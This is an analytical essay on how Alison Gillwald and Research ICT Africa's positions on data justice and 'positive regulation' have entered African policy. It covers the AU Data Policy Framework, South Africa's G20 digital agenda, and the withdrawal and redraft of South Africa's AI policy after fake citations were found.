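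In another of their cases, algorithms used in American health care cut the number of Black patients identified as needing extra care by more than half. The data included Black patients, but the best-known of these algorithms used past spending as a measure of need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so more records of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

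Inclusion can also expose people to new harms. A facial recognition system that identifies Black women more accurately also makes them easier to track. For this reason, the data justice brief includes a right to remain invisible, and RIA's submission would ban some uses, such as predicting from biometric data who is likely to commit a crime. In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) describes a related "paradox of participation" in AI governance, where institutions can include people while the structures that harm them stay the same. More representation on its own may only give companies more data, so Gillwald's remedy also needs the economic and collective rights she asks for elsewhere.

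### Do African rules help when the chips and models are foreign?

*Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, a 2026 article from the South African foreign policy institute SAIIA, argues that "authority follows ownership". Africa has about 1% of the world's data centre capacity, and the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power used to train advanced AI. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer some independence because their makers cannot switch them off, but they still run on foreign chips. The article recommends that countries pool computing power and negotiate together for better access. Even that is difficult. Kenya, for example, suspended a billion-dollar data centre in May 2026 because it would have used a third of the country's generating capacity.

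In *Africa is writing AI rules faster than the world notices*, Sidney (2026) accepts that African countries already have many rules that affect AI, but sees a risk of "governance without power", in which governments lack the leverage to enforce them.

Governments control what they buy and how their officials use it. *Rewriting the rules* proposes that when an AI system helps allocate welfare or guide the police, the law should treat its use as administrative action. Judges could then ask whether a decision was lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair, regardless of who owned the chips the system ran on.

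Gillwald's economic measures depend more on where a company is. A telecommunications regulator has leverage over a mobile operator because the operator needs a licence and has masts in the country, while a foreign platform may not have an office there. RIA notes in its submission that African phone companies, banks, retailers and mines have become major holders of data. It would be much easier to start compulsory data sharing with these companies. This could help local firms, but it would not reduce the power of the foreign companies that most concern Gillwald.

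### Cost, local power and investment

Critics of separate rules point first to their cost. In Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance*, Kojo Boakye of Meta says it is difficult to operate under different data protection laws across Africa and asks for more harmonisation. Meta has an obvious interest in this, but a small African company that wants to sell in several countries has the same problem. A small state can also save money by using existing standards and guidance. Gillwald and her co-authors agree that common frameworks are useful, and they want countries to share principles and adapt the details. African governments could harmonise their rules with one another without copying the EU's.

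Positive regulation may need stronger institutions than negative regulation does, which is a more awkward problem for Gillwald. A regulator that struggles to investigate data leaks will also struggle to decide which data a company must share, with whom and at what price. In the Telkom case, it took seven years just to establish that the authorities could proceed. RIA's use of foreign cost studies in Namibia suggests a partial answer, but that was also borrowing, and phone call fees are easier to compare than datasets.

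Geography may also be the wrong way to divide the problem. Anthony and colleagues argue that many AI harms come from inequality and power imbalances, and affect marginalised people in Europe and North America too. Png writes of "economic Souths in the geographic North and Norths in the geographic South". Gillwald would largely agree, because her surveys show how unequal people are within each African country. The data justice brief warns that governments may use data localisation (requiring data to stay in the country) to control citizens without benefiting them. This weakens any claim that rules are just because they are African, though not the claim that a law needs a regulator able to enforce it.

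Anthony and colleagues note that governments worry that protecting the public will drive investors away. Writing for the Free Market Foundation, Zulu (2026) argues in *Why the Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft AI Policy is Justified* that EU-style rules slow innovation and favour large firms, which can afford the cost of compliance. He prefers market liberalisation. Gillwald also objects to copying European rules, but she wants different regulation rather than less. She could answer that access rules can help small firms compete. Compulsory data sharing could still discourage companies from collecting data or entering a small market, and neither Zulu's column nor Gillwald's essay gives figures for the size of that effect.

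## How far have Gillwald's positions entered policy?

Gillwald's arguments come closest to official policy in the African Union's Data Policy Framework, which RIA helped to prepare. The framework does not bind governments, and only a few are known to have acted on it. At the G20 in 2025, some of RIA's requests appeared in a text that the ministers did not adopt. A government department is still rewriting South Africa's AI policy, on which Gillwald now advises.

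### The African Union Data Policy Framework

In 2021 the African Union Commission, the AU's secretariat, commissioned RIA to support work on a data policy for the continent. GIZ, the German development agency, funded RIA's part. According to Research ICT Africa's *African Union Data Policy Framework*, RIA gave technical assistance to a task team that the Commission had convened to draft the policy. The AU's Executive Council endorsed the policy at its 2–3 February 2022 session. RIA then began work on an implementation plan, with a tool for assessing each country's capacity and a checklist for monitoring progress.

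The acknowledgements in the African Union's *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022) name 27 people, including staff of the World Bank, the ITU and the GSMA, but not Gillwald, who was RIA's executive director at the time. They credit RIA and GIZ with "financial and technical support". CSEA, a Nigerian economics think tank that interviewed Gillwald about the framework, says it was produced under her supervision, which may overstate her role.

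The framework's wording is better evidence. It describes data as "naturally non-excludable" and compares open data to free-to-air broadcasting, and Gillwald uses the same phrase and comparison. A page later, the AU calls for a move beyond "negative compliance regulation to positive enabling regulation". It also argues that first-generation rights are not enough, as Gillwald and her co-authors did in their T20 brief two years later. The framework also contains, almost word for word, her June 2025 complaint about "individualised notions of privacy". RIA staff probably drafted these passages, though Gillwald could have picked up some of the phrases from the framework.

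Several of the recommendations also match hers. The AU wants people to be able to move their data between providers, so that gig workers can change platforms. It wants competition, sector and data regulators to work together, and African researchers and entrepreneurs to have access to non-personal data and some kinds of personal data. A passage on "data deserts" makes her point that offline people are missing from the data.

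Others also made these arguments. The AU credits the World Bank with the idea that data could support a new social contract, and links that idea to open data, common standards and data sharing. The AU also thanks three World Bank staff. The match in wording suggests that RIA shaped how the AU made the case, but not that the AU would have ignored access without RIA.

The AU is further from Gillwald on some points. It wants data to cross borders "as freely as possible" while countries share the benefits fairly, whereas she doubts that free flow can be fair to Africa. It also recommends more data sharing through AFRIPOL, the AU's body for police cooperation, which has little to do with her agenda. None of its main recommendations would oblige a company to share its data with competitors. The AU says governments should "promote" sharing, which is much weaker than the mandatory sharing in the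 T20 brief.

The framework is not legally binding, as CIPESA, an African internet policy and digital rights organisation, notes in *Five Takeaways From the 2022 African Union Data Policy Framework Brief*. Each government has to turn it into national policy or law, and the AU expects poorer countries to do so gradually. The paper *African Union's data policy framework and data protection in Africa* predicts that member states will probably ignore it, as they ignored the Malabo Convention, the AU's earlier treaty on cybersecurity and personal data. The paper also finds that the framework adds little to data protection because more progressive international models already exist. That finding concerns privacy, but the AU's main departure from earlier policy was to look beyond privacy to the economic uses of data.

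GIZ's *The Strategic Leap of Unifying Data Governance Frameworks in Africa* lists seven of the AU's 55 members as working on national data governance in line with the framework: Burundi, the Democratic Republic of Congo, The Gambia, Lesotho, Mozambique, Sierra Leone and South Africa. The list is not a full count, because it includes only countries in a programme that GIZ helps to run, and being on it does not mean that a country has adopted a policy. Mozambique, the only case GIZ describes in detail, started in July 2025 and held a workshop that December to validate a draft of its first national data governance policy.

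Rwanda has a project closer to Gillwald's interest in public statistics. Digital Watch's *The Digital Town Square Problem*, a record of a 2023 Internet Governance Forum session, describes a gender data lab in the national statistics office, set up as part of efforts to carry out the AU framework.

Much of the money for this work is European. Germany's development ministry and the EU supported a recent AU workshop on follow-up frameworks, according to Panapress, under the same programme that GIZ helps to run. So the main African alternative to copying Europe's rules depends partly on European funding, just as RIA's surveys depend on foreign grants. The framework's wording gives little sign that the funders imposed a European model, but a government that acts only while a donor is paying may stop when the funding ends.

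African officials and researchers also disagree about what should come first. At the June 2025 forum on data governance that Digital Watch recorded, Bitange Ndemo, Kenya's ambassador to the EU, suggested reconsidering the AU's approach. He thought governments were regulating data before they understood what it could do for people, and he wanted to show citizens practical benefits first. Salima Bah, Sierra Leone's communications minister, attributed her country's progress to dedicated institutions and the president's support. Wakabi Wairagala of CIPESA thought regional groups such as the East African Community could implement AU policy more easily than the whole continent could at once. Gillwald was not on the panel, but Chetty, who was about to take over at RIA, pointed to fragmented laws, weak enforcement and too little attention to users.

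### South Africa's G20 presidency

South Africa chaired the G20 in 2025, and its communications department ran the Digital Economy Working Group, where officials negotiated a text for their ministers. RIA was one of the group's knowledge partners, along with the ITU, UNESCO and the World Bank. These partners prepared papers and guidelines and held workshops for the negotiators. Gillwald was also the elected co-chair of the T20 task force on digital transformation. According to RIA's *Leveraging the G20 and T20 for an African Digital Transformation Agenda*, she drew together the task force's policy briefs and made recommendations.

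The T20 communiqué set three digital priorities for the G20: fund the statistics that digital policy needs, support national and regional data governance, and put people first in digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments). The first closely matches Gillwald's case for demand-side surveys. RIA also took that case to the working group, at a session where a Statistics South Africa official discussed how the country could pay for such data and speakers drew on Brazil's experience. RIA's *Reflections from the Think20 Task Force on Digital Transformation* credits Gillwald's co-leadership with making equity and rights-based data governance prominent. However, this is RIA's assessment of its own founder, and think tanks from many countries contributed to the communiqué.

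Research ICT Africa's *Building camels, not horses* (2025) recounts that the working group met for the last time in Cape Town from 22 to 25 September, and the ministers met on 29 September. The United States rejected the proposed ministerial declaration. G20 ministers normally issue a declaration only if every member agrees, so South Africa instead issued a chair's statement, which records the discussion and the chair's priorities without committing the members. RIA gives no reason for the American rejection, though it had reported earlier in the year that international tensions were making agreement harder, especially on regulating new technologies. The G20's separate task force on AI also ended with a *Chair’s Statement* (2025), dated 30 September.

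In *A networked approach to capacity building*, Research ICT Africa (RIA) called the resulting digital agenda "vague and non-committal" and complained that the chair's text did not formalise rights-centred AI governance or digital and data justice. The complaint about justice is accurate, but the one about rights is harder to sustain. The chair's text, published as the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group* (2025), refers to human rights throughout and reaffirms that approaches to AI governance should be consistent with them. It provides no means of enforcing those rights, but a G20 declaration would not have done so either.

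The table compares RIA's aims for the final negotiations with the chair's statement.

| What RIA wanted | What the chair's statement contains |
|---|---|
| Fair access to data for researchers | Thanks to South Africa for voluntary guidelines on access for researchers and small AI firms |
| More money for statistics on digital inclusion | Support for collecting disaggregated data, but no commitment to pay for it |
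| Help for small firms to use digital technology | A section on small firms, mainly about finance, skills and access to markets |
| Stronger regulation of deepfakes | Discussion of detection, watermarks and labels, but no commitment to regulate |
| "Equitable, inclusive and just" technology | A heading on "equitable, inclusive, trustworthy and sustainable" AI |

On open data, the statement comes close to Gillwald's position. The meeting "committed to advancing open data as a public good" and encouraged governments to create data pools that small firms could use. But companies would share data voluntarily, and the statement also endorses "data free flow with trust", a long-standing G20 phrase for moving data across borders with safeguards. The ministers' target for inclusion was to halve the gender digital divide by 2030. Gillwald's survey work shows that a country could meet this target by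 connecting better-off women while poor women stayed offline.

South Africa thanked RIA and 14 other organisations by name at the end of the statement, so readers cannot tell from the text alone which organisation was responsible for a particular sentence. RIA's influence can be partly tested on statistics and deepfakes, because it had set out its priorities for both before the final meetings. It got much less than it wanted on both.

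In November, South Africa went ahead with a leaders' declaration in Johannesburg despite an American boycott. Reuters' *G20 declaration in defiance of US marks rare victory for multilateralism* (2025) reports that all the members except the United States and Argentina supported it. The leaders reaffirmed the G20's 2019 AI principles and repeated earlier commitments on human rights, privacy, transparency and human oversight, according to TechCabal's *Africa at the centre*. They also launched the AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform meant to give African countries better access to computing power, training and representative datasets. The declaration also noted a UNESCO-led facility that helps governments write AI policy.

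The initiative is in the spirit of Gillwald's positive regulation, but it is a promise of resources and does not change market rules. TechCabal asked who would run it and whether it would attract substantial funding. John Kirton, director of the G20 Research Group, told the outlet that African governments would have to provide budgets and stronger regulators themselves. The United States, which had opposed the declaration, took over the G20 presidency for 2026.

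### South Africa's AI policy

South Africa published its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* for comment on 10 April 2026. The draft included a plan to regulate high-risk uses first, in the 2026/27 financial year, and to publish draft requirements for medium- and low-risk uses in the same period. Like the EU's risk-based rules, this is mostly what Gillwald calls negative regulation. The plan also provided for separate AI strategies for different sectors.

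Two weeks later, on 24 April, Article One, a public benefit organisation, wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, about at least six references in the draft AI policy to sources that did not exist. Malatsi announced the withdrawal of the draft on 26 April. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the most plausible explanation was that staff had included citations generated by AI without checking them. The department suspended two officials. On 5 June the government announced that cabinet had approved the withdrawal, as reported in SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), and the notice appeared in the Government Gazette a week later.

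In May, Malatsi appointed Gillwald and six other experts to review the policy. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, chairs the panel. The other members are Vukosi Marivate, an AI researcher; Heather Irvine, a competition lawyer; Tshepo Feela of the National Planning Commission; Jabu Mtsweni, who works on cybersecurity; and Lufuno Tshikalange, a specialist in data privacy law. Rosman said the minister had chosen them personally, according to MyBroadband's *South Africa officially withdraws draft AI policy with fake AI sources* (2026).

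*Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Jeanette Morwane, a senior official in the department, told members of parliament that the panel advises the department, which does the redrafting. The panel can assess the policy positions in the withdrawn draft, recommend changes with reasons, supply real sources to replace the invented ones, and answer questions from the minister. Once the department has finished, the panel gives a final opinion on whether the new text reflects its recommendations, but it cannot make the department accept them.

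Under its terms of reference, the panel may recommend expanding parts of the policy as well as correcting them, so Gillwald could argue for rules on access to data or for better statistics. But the panel must work from a document in which the department sets out the government's priorities, and must judge the draft against "international best practice", a standard that she has often questioned. Malatsi told MPs that few people had contested the substance of the draft before the references came to light, so he may not be looking for a very different policy. If the new version includes strong measures on competition, Irvine could just as easily have proposed them as Gillwald.

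Gillwald does not appear to have commented publicly on the redraft. Rosman has spoken to the press, most recently in TechCentral's *Benjamin Rosman on SA's AI policy, jobs and rogue AI* (4 December 2026), but his interviews are not evidence of her views.

The timetable has slipped. In May the department planned to send the new draft to cabinet by November and publish it for comment in January 2027. Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that by September Malatsi was promising a draft by March. Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the redraft is now due before cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that. The 30 November deadline was presumably for an internal stage, since cabinet was not expecting the document by then. It is unclear what was due or whether the team delivered it.

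The public will not see the redrafted AI policy until cabinet approves it for comment (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*). In November, officials told parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief members on the redraft (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*). MPs were also considering a dedicated AI law, which would bind companies, unlike a policy document.

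Meanwhile, President Cyril Ramaphosa has given his government 90 days to write a separate AI action plan with four immediate priorities. He did so after returning in November from the United States, where he met technology firms and investors. Mzekandaba (2026), in *President gives govt 90 days to develop AI action plan*, reported the order on 23 November, which puts the deadline in late February 2027. The government could therefore settle its immediate priorities for AI before cabinet considers the policy on which Gillwald is advising.
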